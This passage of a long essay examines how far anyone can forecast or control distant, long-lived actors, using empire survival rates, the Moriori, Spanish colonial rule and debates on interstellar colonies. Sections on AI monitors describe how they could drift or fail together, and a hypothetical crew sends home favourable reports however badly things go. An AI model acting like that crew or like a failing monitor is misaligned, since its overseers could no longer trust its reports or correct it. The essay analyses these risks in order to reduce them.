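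Daepp and colleagues' estimates of the half-life ranged from 7 to 12 years, depending largely on how they treated companies that were still alive when the data ended. That range makes a large difference over longer periods. They calculate that at a risk of 10% a year, 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the existence of centuries-old companies, especially in Japan and Europe. But when they included the surviving companies, one of their methods gave a risk of 5.8% a year. At that rate, about 300,000 companies would reach 100 and about 900 would reach 200.

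Both of these rates fit a company lifetime of about ten years fairly well, yet one predicts hundreds of very old companies and the other none. Anyone who measured an AI system's drift rate over a few decades and projected it over a millennium would face the same difficulty.

### When a name outlives its values

A company can "die" in these statistics while changing very little. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the company deaths that Daepp and colleagues counted, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. A company bought by a rival may keep making the same product with the same staff.

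A name can also survive a complete change of purpose. In Ciliberti's database, the Roman and Byzantine Empires are one state, while each Chinese dynasty is a new one. But Roman emperors persecuted Christians and their successors made Christianity the official religion, which was arguably a larger change in values than some changes of dynasty in China. The longest-lived entries, Elam in what is now Iran and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India, lasted about 2,000 years each. If every empire faced the same constant risk of ending, we would expect about 0.2 of the 168 to last that long. Either a few empires are unusually durable or a single name covers several quite different states.

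The Catholic Church has kept much better records of its beliefs than most states have. Catholics still recite a fourth-century creed with few changes. One change, a phrase about the Holy Spirit that Western churches added, contributed to the split with the Eastern churches. The Church's rules on money have changed much more. In 1179, when usury meant charging interest on a loan, a church council denied communion and Christian burial to open usurers. The Church now accepts ordinary interest, and the Vatican has its own bank.

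Whether this counts as value drift depends on why the rule changed. Defenders of the Church's consistency say that it still condemns exploiting a borrower, and that lending at interest is no longer exploitative now that every lender could invest the money elsewhere. If the bishops of 1179 would have accepted that argument, the Church applied an old value to a new economy; otherwise, its values drifted. Either way, a forecaster in 1179 could have predicted the creed correctly and still been wrong about the bank. Similarly, a home government might find after 1,000 years that its crew still recited the founding charter but had reinterpreted every clause that affected people at home.

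How often states end is therefore a poor measure of how fast values change. It overestimates the change when new rulers keep the old goals, and underestimates it when old institutions adopt new ones.

### The Moriori and the Māori

The Moriori are the indigenous people of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, and share Polynesian ancestors with the Māori. According to Moriori traditions reported by the NZ Herald, one group of settlers came directly from eastern Polynesia and a later one probably came from New Zealand's North Island. The islanders then lived apart from the mainland for centuries, so their history is a natural experiment in how separation affects values.

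Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, recounts that the early settlers fought one another until a chief named Nunuku-whenua forbade murder and cannibalism. He told the combatants "never again let there be war as this day has seen", and laid a curse on anyone who disobeyed. From then on, according to the NZ Herald, Moriori settled disputes by fighting hand to hand with sticks, and stopped when one of them drew blood.

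Outsiders returned in 1791, when a British ship called at the islands. Māori also came as crew on sealing and whaling ships, and Te Ara says some of them settled alongside the Moriori. In late 1835, about 900 members of two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a British ship in two voyages. Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that handles historical Māori and Moriori claims, says the tribes had heard the islands were attractive and believed the Moriori would offer little resistance. The Moriori welcomed and fed them.

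When the newcomers began to walk the land to claim it, about 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. Te Ara reports that the younger men wanted to fight, arguing that they outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The elders replied that Nunuku's Law was a covenant with their gods that nobody could break, and they prevailed. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, the newcomers, following their own custom, killed between a fifth and a sixth of the Moriori and enslaved the rest. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, many of them from disease. Moriori later took pride in not having killed a single Māori.

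Some of this is disputed. Te Ara puts the number initially killed at around 300 on one page and over 200 on another. It also reports several versions of how the early fighting ended, so the origin of the law rests on oral tradition. In a submission on New Zealand's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*, Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri, who represent the tribe on the islands today, questioned the accuracy of the bill's historical account. The parliamentary committee examining the bill judged the account an accurate summary of facts agreed between the Moriori and the Crown, but Ngāti Mutunga were not part of that agreement.

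The main outline is still informative about separated societies. Peoples with common ancestors came to hold opposite norms on killing within a few centuries, less than half the length of the crew's outward voyage as measured at home. According to tradition, the Moriori norm changed once, suddenly, after a crisis and then stayed stable for centuries without error correction, resets or an AI to enforce the law, which does not resemble a random walk. The mainland also changed, as muskets transformed warfare there in the decades before 1835.

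The newcomers also correctly expected little resistance from the Moriori, who kept to Nunuku's Law. A civilisation that locked in a rule against violence would be as easy for others to exploit as to trust. The Moriori had less evidence for predicting the newcomers. The Māori they knew were small numbers of sailors who had settled among them peacefully, which gave little warning of what 900 people in search of land would do.

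The Moriori are a single case, famous because it ended so badly. Other island peoples separated without coming to disagree so sharply, so the case shows how far norms can diverge in a few centuries but is weak evidence of how often they do. The council could also have decided differently. Before it met, an outsider who knew only the law would have predicted the outcome confidently, but would have been much less sure after listening to the younger men.

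### Which causes of past change would disappear

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four reasons past governments did not stay the same: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that each could matter much less in future, so past instability is weak evidence that stability is impossible.

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Foreigners can also change a society without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose work the paper cites, argues that Communist Party members in the Soviet Union lost faith partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreigners to fear until it sent out colonies it could not control. AI rulers would be no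 less vulnerable than human ones to a stronger neighbour, though they might be less tempted by a neighbour's standard of living.

Ageing and death would no longer remove rulers if AI systems held office. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Sandberg estimates that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule. These claims are compatible, because Caplan is concerned with what happens when a leader is replaced and Sandberg with how often ageing is the reason. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* describes evidence that fits Sandberg's estimate. From 221 BCE to 1911 CE, the chance that a Chinese emperor's reign would end in a given year stayed the same however long the emperor had ruled, and half of all reigns ended within ten years. If old age had been the main cause, that chance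 should have risen during a long reign.

A half-life of ten years means an average reign of about 14 years, or 69 successions in a millennium. If each new ruler had a 1% chance of abandoning a founding policy, the policy would have a 50% chance of surviving the millennium. Adding four years to the average reign would cut the number of successions to 54 and raise that chance to only 58%. Policies towards distant places can be especially vulnerable. A history quoted on Overcoming Bias says that Ming China sent seven huge fleets across the Indian Ocean from 1405 and then abruptly stopped in 1433, partly because a more conservative emperor objected to them.

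An AI-run government could avoid nearly all of these successions by keeping the same ruler. But if it replaced its ruling AI with an improved version every 14 years, it would have as many successions as imperial China.

New technology has changed values by favouring some societies over others and by changing how ideas spread. Farming brought large groups of people together under hierarchies, which probably made them more accepting of inequality. Printing helped Protestantism spread. AI systems would probably strengthen this effect at first, because they would invent things faster than people do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect such changes to stop once a civilisation has invented every major technology, and perhaps earlier if one coalition is so dominant that no invention could help its rivals enough to threaten it. They also expect an aligned AGI's values to constrain its methods less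 than people's values constrain theirs, so it could adopt a new way of organising society without coming to believe in it.

A rebellion would have little chance against a dominant government whose soldiers and officials were aligned AIs. But if the alignment were faulty, all the soldiers might share the fault and change sides on the same day, which no human army has ever done.

Of the four causes, only death from old age would disappear simply because AI systems were in charge. The other three would disappear only if, respectively, alignment held, one power had no rivals within reach, and invention ended. Removing only some of the causes would help less than it might seem. Suppose each of the four caused a quarter of the 0.34% yearly risk that empires faced.

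| Causes remaining | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.34% | 3.5% |
| Two | 0.17% | 19% |
| One | 0.08% | 43% |

Even a society that had eliminated three of the four would be more likely than not to fall within a millennium.

These rates are also measured per calendar year, in societies where politics moves at human speed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that faster thought could speed up wars and shifts of power as well as research. If a society ran 100 times faster than ours and its risks rose in proportion, an average lifetime of 300 years would shrink to three. They suggest that human leaders might have to make society far more stable than it is today just to stay in power, or even alive, for the rest of their natural lives. Once they had done that, they could perhaps make the stability last much longer with little extra effort. The same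 technology could therefore produce very short-lived governments or very long-lived ones, and a forecast based on the average empire might be wrong in either direction.

### Testing forecasts over centuries

Survival rates give a forecaster a starting point, but they also make skill hard to measure. Someone who knew nothing about the empires in Ciliberti's database could have predicted, at any moment, that every one would last another 25 years and been right about 92% of the time. The same person could have predicted that none would last another 1,000 years and been right more than 96% of the time. Knowledge of a particular empire would help most where the odds are close to even, which is about 200 years ahead, too far for any human forecaster to live to see the outcome.

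Forecasts of values are even harder to score. Historians can usually agree within a few decades on when an empire ended, but they could argue indefinitely about whether the Church has kept the values it held in 1179. A home government that wanted to learn from its forecasts would have to write them as specific questions, such as whether the crew will let a later ship land, and preserve the questions and the rules for judging the answers.

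Researchers could avoid the wait by training an AI system only on texts written before, say, 1700 and asking it to predict the following two centuries. It would have much less to learn from than modern systems have, and the researchers would have to make sure its training data contained no later knowledge. Good results would show some skill at predicting human societies over 200 years, but they would be much weaker evidence that the system could predict a society whose rulers never die and can be copied.

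## Whether a home government could control expeditions and colonies at other stars

A government that sends people to another star has to settle their instructions before they leave, because later corrections would arrive too late. If something goes wrong at a colony 50 light years away in year 0, the news reaches home in year 50. An order sent the same day arrives in year 100, and the government learns in year 150 whether it worked. A ship that left with the order and travelled at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about six months after it. A crew 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for an answer.

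A problem can grow a great deal in the century between a colony's first report and the arrival of the government's reply. If 1% of the colonists want independence when the report leaves, and the ratio of supporters to opponents grows by 5% a year, 57% will want it when the reply arrives. The government would have written its reply about a fringe movement that had since become a majority.

If the home government is as likely to fall as past empires were on average, it has about a 16% chance of falling during the 50 years that its order is on the way. The colonists would then receive orders from a government that no longer existed, and later from its replacement. The founders would have to tell them in advance whether to obey whoever holds office at home, which would give any usurper control of the colony, or only orders that agree with the original charter, which would let the colonists decide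 which orders count.

If the colonists ran at a thousandth of human speed, they would experience the century as about five weeks and have little time to drift before the order arrived. But the colony would still need faster minds to deal with fires and visitors, and those minds would experience the whole century and have time to drift.

### Why a government might ban colonies

Hanson described what a government in this position might do while looking for the best available story in which some UFO reports are sightings of aliens. He does not claim that the story is good enough to believe. It has to explain why a civilisation millions of years old would leave the visible universe unused and yet send visitors here.

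Hanson thinks a single government is feasible within one star system, because messages arrive fairly quickly and it is easy to see and shoot at almost anything. Such a government becomes much harder to set up or maintain once self-sufficient colonies at other stars can grow as fast as the home system. These colonies would reduce the relative status of the leaders at home. They would also let people escape rules that the majority considers morally essential, such as a ban on brain emulation or advanced AI. Hanson thinks a government might try to control its colonies through surveillance, political officers and threats to destroy them from a distance, but that banning colonies would be far easier.

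If such a government had a strong reason to send an expedition anyway, it would tightly control the crew. In Hanson's story, planners at home make most of the key decisions before departure. The crew has little discretion and works under strict rules of engagement. It can make or gather very little beyond what the planners expected it to need, so it depends on home for other supplies. Political officers watch the administrators.

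Any government that feared a breakaway, including a human one, would have the same incentives as the aliens in Hanson's story. UFO reports don't support this reasoning, because Hanson built the story to fit them. Human history supports it somewhat better, because secure and isolated regimes have often discouraged contact with outsiders, but no government has yet faced this particular choice.

Restrictions set by a home government keep a crew predictable only while events follow the plan. Hanson suggests that the aliens in his scenario may have planned for a slowly growing civilisation and then found a fast-growing one. In his scenario, their administrators continue their scheduled tasks and send home favourable reports however badly things are going. They put off any big decision until the choice is obvious, while keeping weapons ready that could kill everyone on Earth. An outsider could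 forecast this crew's routine for centuries but have no idea what it would do when the routine broke down. Even good instructions would leave gaps. Suppose a colony faces one major decision a year, its instructions cover 95% of them, and getting advice from home takes a century. About five uncovered cases will then come up in the time it takes to get advice on one.

A colony's dependence on supplies also gives the home government less control than it appears to. If the government sends a supply ship every year at 99% of the speed of light to a colony 50 light-years away, about 50 ships are in flight at any moment. News of a revolt would take 50 years to reach the government, and after it stopped the shipments, ships already in flight would keep arriving for another 50. The rebels would have a century of deliveries in which to learn to make the supplies themselves. The government could put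 an AI system on each ship to inspect the colony before unloading, but its control would then depend more on that system's judgement than on the supplies.

### Spanish rule in Mexico and Peru

Human governments have often had to decide how much discretion to give officials they could not supervise. In the sixteenth century, Spain could wait a year or more for a reply to a letter sent to its American colonies. Colonial officials used a formula from medieval Castile, *obedezco pero no cumplo*, or "I obey but do not comply". If an official thought an order rested on bad information or would cause serious harm, he could acknowledge the king's authority, suspend the order and ask the king to reconsider.

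In November 1542, Charles V issued the New Laws to phase out the encomienda, a grant that entitled a Spanish settler to tribute and labour from indigenous communities. Each grant would return to the Crown when its holder died. Settlers in Mexico and Peru were furious. In Mexico, the royal inspector Francisco Tello de Sandoval and the viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, suspended the most contested provisions while the settlers appealed. In 1545 the Crown dropped the rule that grants ended with the holder's death, and Mexico stayed loyal. In Peru, the viceroy Blasco Núñez Vela insisted on enforcing the laws. Gonzalo Pizarro led the settlers in revolt, and his forces killed the viceroy in battle in January 1546.

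The Crown recovered Peru by giving its next envoy, Pedro de la Gasca, more discretion. He brought almost no troops, but he could pardon rebels and hand out rewards. He won over the commanders of Pizarro's fleet, raised an army locally, and defeated and executed Pizarro in April 1548. About five and a half years had passed since the Crown issued the laws, long enough for perhaps five exchanges of letters. Five exchanges with a colony 50 light years away would take 500 years.

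The comparison between Mexico and Peru is imperfect because Peru's settlers had been fighting each other for years before the viceroy arrived, so a more flexible man might also have failed. By allowing discretion, the Crown kept Mexico but gave up much of what the laws were for, and indigenous communities went on owing tribute to the settlers. A home government that lets its colonists suspend orders may likewise keep their formal loyalty but lose most of what it wanted from them.

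The Crown also had a hold over its officials. Viceroys hoped for further appointments and faced a judicial inquiry into their conduct when they left office. A home government would have no such hold over a crew that was never coming back, because the crew would have no careers at home to protect.

### Overseers, interpreters and distant threats

A government could avoid the delay by sending supervisors along. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that colonies at many stars would eventually bring about a catastrophe for all of them. The commenter Buck replied that people will probably find some way to enforce laws, such as AI monitors that travel with the colonists and forcibly stop them from doing certain things. These monitors would do the job of Hanson's political officers. The government would then have to predict what the monitors will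 do instead of what the colonists will want in 1,000 years.

That is probably easier, since designers can test and reset a monitor more freely than a person. A monitor can also have a narrow task, such as stopping colonists from building certain weapons or launching unauthorised ships, which leaves it much less to interpret than upholding a whole charter would. But a short list of forbidden things will miss any weapon that nobody imagined when the ship left.

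Monitors help most if they fail for different reasons than the colonists do. If the colonists have a 30% chance of turning against home within 1,000 years, and the monitors have an independent 1% chance of failing by then, the chance that both happen is 0.3%. However, the monitors would spend those centuries reading the colonists' records and hearing their arguments. In experiments by Menon and colleagues, many AI agents that took over from an agent that had drifted also drifted. If the monitors failed in half the cases where the colonists turned, the chance of losing the colony would be 15%.

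Monitors also need someone to settle what the rules mean. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution consult a stored mind on hard cases. A single interpreter at home could give every colony the same answer, but a colony 50 light years away would wait a century for a reply. New rulings would also reach colonies at different times. A colony 10 light years from home could receive a ruling 40 years before the more distant colony did, and during those years each could follow the law as it knew it while breaking the law as the other knew it.

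A copy of the interpreter at each colony could answer at once, but the copies would hear different evidence and might come to disagree. The government could treat local rulings as provisional and have the original review them, much as the king reviewed suspended orders. But by the time a reversal arrived, the colony might depend so heavily on the first ruling that undoing it would do more harm than the mistake had.

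A threat to destroy disloyal colonies would be slow to carry out. If a colony 50 light years away revolted, and the home government launched a weapon at 99% of the speed of light on the day it heard the news, the weapon would hit about 100 years after the revolt began. Ships that had left the colony at the same speed when the revolt began would by then be almost 100 light years from it. The government would also be killing people for something that others did a century earlier, based on a report it could not check.

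Finnveden, replying to Stone, gave a reason to doubt that such weapons would hit anything that can move. The attacker must concentrate a lot of energy on a very small area, and defenders can move unpredictably. An attacker 50 light years away sees where a target was 50 years ago, and a laser beam takes another 50 years to arrive. A free-floating habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of that century would end it about 3 million kilometres from its expected position, eight times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Planets cannot dodge, so the threat would mainly frighten settlers who stayed on them.

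Finnveden gives a less than 50% chance, without much confidence, that attackers have the advantage in space. Stone first thought that attackers would have it, but now thinks that physics favours defenders. If defenders do have the advantage, colonies have less to fear from each other, but the home government also loses its last means of punishing them.

### One colony in a thousand

Even very reliable control will fail somewhere if a government has to rely on it often enough. If each of 1,000 colonies independently has a 99.9% chance of staying loyal over some period, the chance that all of them do is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For a 90% chance of keeping all 1,000, each colony would need about a 99.99% chance of staying loyal. With a million colonies, each would need about a 99.99999% chance.

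Even a 99.9% chance that a colony will not drift over 1,000 years is demanding. It requires a drift rate of 0.0001% a year, about 1/700 of the rate that gives a single colony an even chance of not drifting.

The harm from losing control of one colony depends on what it can do to the others. Most breakaway colonies might only want to be left alone. Stone considers events that could ruin a spacefaring civilisation's prospects, however large it had become. These include a hostile superintelligence, self-replicating machines built to find and destroy every civilisation in the galaxy, and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space. If vacuum decay is possible, a sufficiently violent experiment might set it off in one small region, and it would then spread at the speed of light and tear apart all the matter it reached.

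A single colony could start such an event, on purpose or by accident. Stone reasons that if each star system has a nonzero chance of doing so in a given period, the chance that at least one does approaches 100% as the number of systems and centuries grows. He concludes that catastrophe is practically inevitable unless some system of government prevents it everywhere. That government would have to spread at least as fast as the colonists and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would also have to know every route to catastrophe, watch for all of them and be strong enough to intervene. Stone remarks that these last three requirements basically describe God. He would ban interstellar travel until someone has worked out how to meet the requirements.

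In the comments, Toby Ord gave a simple model in which settling more planets first reduces the danger and then increases it. In each century, every planet has a 10% chance of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle a lost planet, so civilisation as a whole ends only if all the planets fail in the same century or one of them destroys the rest. The table gives the model's results for several numbers of planets.

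| Settled planets | Chance per century that all fail separately | Chance per century that one destroys all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | practically nil | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | practically nil | 63% | 63% |

Six planets is the safest number at these rates, which Ord chose arbitrarily. The model supports Stone's worry about very large numbers of colonies, but it counts against a complete ban, because a government that allowed no colonies would face a far higher risk than one that allowed 1,000.

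### Whether a catastrophe is inevitable

Stone's conclusion depends on such catastrophes being possible. He gave vacuum decay a 50% chance of being physically possible. If it is impossible, no number of colonies can cause it, so on his own figures its probability cannot exceed 50%. Finnveden added that something can be possible in principle without anyone being able to cause it. When Stone answered that advanced enough technology could produce anything physics permits, Finnveden gave the example of a black hole of 10^100 kilograms. Physicists can predict how it would behave, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms.

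Stone can reasonably reply that vacuum decay is one of many candidates, and that people have probably not thought of half of them. But this makes the danger uncertain rather than inevitable.

If the risk of a catastrophe keeps falling fast enough, the catastrophe may never happen, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". If the risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth every century, the risks over all future centuries add up to 10%, leaving about a 90% chance that the catastrophe never happens. Ord thinks indefinite survival requires some steady reduction of this kind. Colonisation makes this harder, because the risk from each system would have to fall faster than the number of systems grows. To keep the total at 1% per century with 100 billion systems, each could contribute only about one chance in 10 trillion per century. Ord thinks humanity might get its overall risk down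 to 1% per century within a few centuries, but is much less sure that anyone could get the risk from each system down to one in 10 trillion.

A disaster spreading at the speed of light could reach two colony probes even if they left in opposite directions at nearly that speed. Another commenter suggested that such probes would separate at nearly twice the speed of light, so nothing could reach both, but a reply in the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* pointed out that speeds do not add up like this in relativity. Two probes that each leave at 70% of the speed of light recede from each other at 94% of it, so the disaster can still travel from one to the other. It would catch a ship moving at 99% of the speed of light with a head start of 100 light years after 10,000 years, or sooner if the ship stopped. The expansion of the universe may eventually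 put some colonies out of each other's reach, but over billions of years.

The timing of the first launch may matter more than any of this. Finnveden expects interstellar colonisation to be so slow and difficult that, if people solve the alignment problem, they will have very capable AI and plenty of time to find solutions before it happens. Stone worries that AI might speed up technology more than wisdom, and that someone will launch too early. An early ship would probably be slow enough for the government to catch it with a faster one. After 200 years at 1% of the speed of light, it would be 2 light years away, and a ship travelling at half the speed of light could catch it in about four years. If the first ship travelled at 99% of the speed of light, no later ship could realistically catch it. Even if a later ship did catch up, the settlers might refuse the government's rules.

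In the same discussion, Stone recalled an argument by the political scientist Daniel Deudney that the point of no return would come as early as a self-sustaining colony on Mars, because its culture would diverge and Earth could not control its actions. The colony would be hard to control because it no longer needed anything from Earth. Light delay would not be the cause, since messages take only about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars.

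### When colonies share a design

The 63% figure assumes that each colony's loyalty is independent of the others'. This would not be true of colonies supervised by copies of the same AI system, because a flaw in that system could turn all of them, and if it had no flaw, all might stay loyal. The table shows three cases in which each colony has a 0.1% chance of turning.

| Cause of disloyalty | Chance that at least one of 1,000 colonies turns | Chance that all 1,000 turn |
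|---|---|---|
| Local events only | 63% | practically nil |
| Local events and a shared flaw, equally likely | 39% | 0.05% |
| A shared flaw only | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The government loses one colony on average in every case, but with identical overseers the colonies rebel all together rather than separately. If one rebel colony could destroy all the others, identical overseers are much better, because they cut the chance of any rebellion from 63% to 0.1%. If rebels could only secede or raid their neighbours, varied overseers are better, because the government would almost certainly keep most of its colonies.

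Doubt about a shared design has a similar effect. A government might think there is a 90% chance that its overseers are sound, in which case they have a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each colony, and a 10% chance that they are poor, in which case they have a 1% chance of failing at each. The average chance of failure per colony is still about 0.1%. But the chance that the overseers fail at one or more of 1,000 colonies is about 10%, and nearly all of that danger comes from the possibility that the design is bad. The government could reduce it by testing the design thoroughly before the first ship leaves, though testing would do little to prevent rebellions with local causes.

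Two colonies with identical software might disagree about everything after 1,000 years and still share a flaw that neither has found. Such a flaw is especially dangerous if colonies can communicate, because an argument that persuades the overseers at one star could reach the others at the speed of light. In the worst case, the 63% chance of losing one colony would become a 63% chance of losing them all.

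Stone has considered cutting groups of colonies off from each other to stop dangerous ideas from spreading. But the isolated groups could not warn each other or compare their overseers' rulings, and they might discover the same dangerous idea independently.

### Making colonies less dangerous

In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone (2026) is less certain about the danger than he was. His estimate of the chance that galaxy-wide catastrophes are real varies from day to day, between 20% and 70%. He argues that they become inevitable only if the actors in space are powerful, numerous and free to diverge from one another, so a government could try to prevent them by removing any one of these conditions.

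A home government could limit colonies' power by forbidding any of them to control more energy than the smallest catastrophe requires, perhaps the output of one star. An enforcer with greater resources would hold colonies to the limit. To have a station within 5 light years of every colony in a region 50 light years in radius, it would need at least 1,000 of them, because the region has 1,000 times the volume that one station covers. The enforcer could then respond to a report within about ten years instead of 100. But each station would be stronger than the colonies around it, and if each were 99.9% likely to stay loyal, there would again be a 63% chance that at least one would not. Stone accepts that an enforcer might become corrupt, drift, or cause the catastrophe itself. Colonies could police each other instead, but a few that disliked the limit could pool their resources and break it.

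Stone quotes a suggestion from Jacob Watts for a less intrusive form of oversight, in which a monitoring system in every colony would look only for forbidden work and instantly delete everything else. It would raise an alarm if it found any such work, but would have little power of its own. Colonists would therefore have less reason to resent it or fear that it would take over. The alarm would be useful only if someone in the same star system could act on it.

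To limit divergence, the government could put the same AI systems in charge of every star and send them updates about newly discovered dangers. Stone acknowledges that the centre would become a single point of failure. Anyone who captured it could send a false update to every colony, and loyal colonies would be the most likely to obey.

To limit numbers, people could live only in the home system and use machines to collect energy and materials elsewhere. Ord suggested other kinds of settlement that could not cause a catastrophe, such as low-technology societies, or virtual worlds whose inhabitants cannot affect anything outside. A forecaster would not need to know what the inhabitants of such a virtual world will want after 1,000 years, but would still need to know what the machines running it will do, and those machines would have far more power than the inhabitants.

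Ord also doubted that extra people add to the danger in the same way as extra star systems. A reckless citizen need not endanger a well-governed system, because its government can restrain him, but nobody can act in time to restrain a reckless system 50 light years away. A home government could therefore settle billions of people around each of a few stars at much less risk than if it spread them over thousands of stars.

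## How far to trust an actor whose news is old or whose clock runs slowly

A home government at least chooses the people it sends, but an independent civilisation has to decide how far to trust a neighbour that it did not design and cannot command. Suppose astronomers on Earth receive a friendly message from a civilisation 500 light years away. The message left 500 years ago, and any response will take at least another 500 years to arrive. If people on Earth reply with the design of a powerful new technology, they are trusting that civilisation to use it well 1,000 years after it wrote to them.

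### What old news is worth

Suppose the power's values have a 0.01% chance of changing in each subjective year (each year its minds live through). The table shows the chance that its values will be unchanged when the design arrives. The last column gives the largest loss Earth could reasonably risk for each unit it hoped to gain, assuming the power will repay the gift if its values are unchanged and use it against Earth if they are not.

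| Speed of the power's minds | Subjective years in 1,000 calendar years | Chance of unchanged values | Loss worth risking per unit of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of human speed | 10 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| Human speed | 1,000 | 90% | 9.5 |
| 100 times human speed | 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.00005 |

The assumption is partly pessimistic, because a power with new values might lose interest in Earth, and partly optimistic, because the friendly message may have been a lie from the start.

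The information about the power's clock speed is as old as the message, and the speed may have changed since. If the message truthfully said that the power's minds ran at a hundredth of human speed, but there is a 10% chance that they sped up to 100 times human speed soon afterwards, the chance of unchanged values falls from 99.9% to about 90%, which is no better than for a power that runs at human speed throughout.

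Old news is a much better guide to a coming attack than to the fate of a gift. A fleet travelling at 99% of the speed of light would take 505 years to cover the 500 light years to Earth, so one that arrives 100 years from now must have left about 95 years after the message did. People on Earth can therefore feel safe from such fleets for the next century if the power's values lasted 95 years after it sent the message, which has a 99% chance if the power runs at human speed. As long as signals keep arriving, news from the power will reach Earth about five years before any such fleet that left at the same time. A laser beam would arrive at the same time as the news that it had been fired.

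### Slow clocks in a fast society

A slow clock protects an actor only against change that comes from its own thinking and living, because the risk of damage, attack or takeover depends on how many calendar years pass. A reader of Centauri Dreams argued that the tiny components of an uploaded mind might be more fragile in space than a brain, which can repair itself after a cosmic ray hits it. Slowing the mind would not reduce the number of cosmic rays that hit it each year. The next table adds a yearly risk that someone conquers, replaces or destroys the power.

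| Yearly risk of takeover or destruction | Chance that the power survives unchanged, at a hundredth of human speed | The same, at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 33% |

At a risk of 0.1% a year, less than a third of what past empires faced, the slow power is hardly a safer partner than the ordinary one. Slowness could also raise the risk, because minds running at a hundredth of human speed would experience thirty days' warning of an attack as only about seven hours.

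In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson says that instabilities in the surrounding civilisation would limit how long slow-running retired uploads could expect to live. He said in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that working uploads would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, and that their era might last only a year or two before something else followed. A retiree running at a thousandth of human speed would experience two calendar years as less than 18 hours, while a typical worker would experience them as 2,000 years. If she spent ten minutes of her own time reading a proposal from the workers, they would wait 19 of their own years for her answer.

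The slow party therefore has to trust the fast one, with little chance to negotiate or notice a change of mood. Ordinary humans would be in a similar position among fast uploads, and Hanson hopes that uploads would treat them as retirees. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) called this argument much weaker than it looks. One reason to doubt it is that workers today protect pensions partly because they expect to draw them, whereas most of Hanson's uploads would be temporary copies with no retirement to look forward to.

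If the friendly message came from slow rulers in a fast society, people on Earth would need to know who maintains the rulers' computers and controls their weapons. A society running at 100 times human speed would almost certainly have changed in 1,000 years, whatever its rulers still wanted. Such a society might be less inclined to visit, though. Hanson expects physical transport to seem so slow to fast uploads that it hugely discourages space travel. At 99% of the speed of light, the trip to Earth takes about 71 years by the ship's clock, which a crew running at 100 times human speed would experience as 7,100 years. The crew could run their minds more slowly during the voyage, or the society could send machines instead.

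### Civilisations that sleep

In the extreme case, a civilisation might stop its clock almost completely. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that advanced aliens might be "aestivating", the biological term for sleeping through a hot season. Their reason is a limit from physics, known as Landauer's principle. To erase one bit of information, a computer must give off heat of at least

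*kT* ln 2,

where *k* is a constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. Even a very efficient computer has to erase some bits to correct its errors. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it will keep cooling for about 1.4 trillion years. At the end of that time, a given amount of energy could pay for about 10^30 times as many erasures as it can today. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore gather resources, go to sleep and wait. To its members, the wait would seem to last no time at all.

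A sleeping civilisation would still have to guard what it owned. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave automatic systems running to keep its own members from waking early and anyone else from wasting its resources. For example, these systems might bar younger civilisations from launching self-replicating probes. Mishaps would gradually destroy individual machines, but Sandberg and colleagues say a system that slowly kept adding backups would have some chance of lasting forever.

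Anyone who met such a civilisation would be dealing with its guards. If the guards could learn and stayed awake at human speed, they would have the 10% chance of drifting in 1,000 years that the sleepers had avoided. Simpler guards would drift less, but their makers would have had to decide in advance how to treat a neighbour they had never met. A civilisation 500 light years away could be asleep and unchanged while its guards attacked every probe from Earth.

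Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the reason for sleeping. Erasing a bit moves disorder somewhere else, and they say that Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assume the disorder must go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of objects at different temperatures, and a heat engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures and put the disorder into the cold one. The number of possible erasures then depends on how much more disorder the objects can absorb, and waiting does not increase that capacity.

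According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilisation gains by waiting only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference in temperature. Until then, the cooling of space gives it an extra reason to expand. Even inert matter would be useful for building containers that trap some of today's radiation for later use. They warn that their model is simplified, and that in a more realistic one waiting might bring no gain even then.

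A quiet region of space may belong to a dormant civilisation if Sandberg and colleagues are right. It is more likely to be empty if Bennett and colleagues are right, since a civilisation with the same goals would be taking everything within reach. On either account, temperature is a poor reason to stay dormant through any particular millennium, because the background radiation cools by only about one part in 14 million in 1,000 years.

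### Promises that cannot bind a successor

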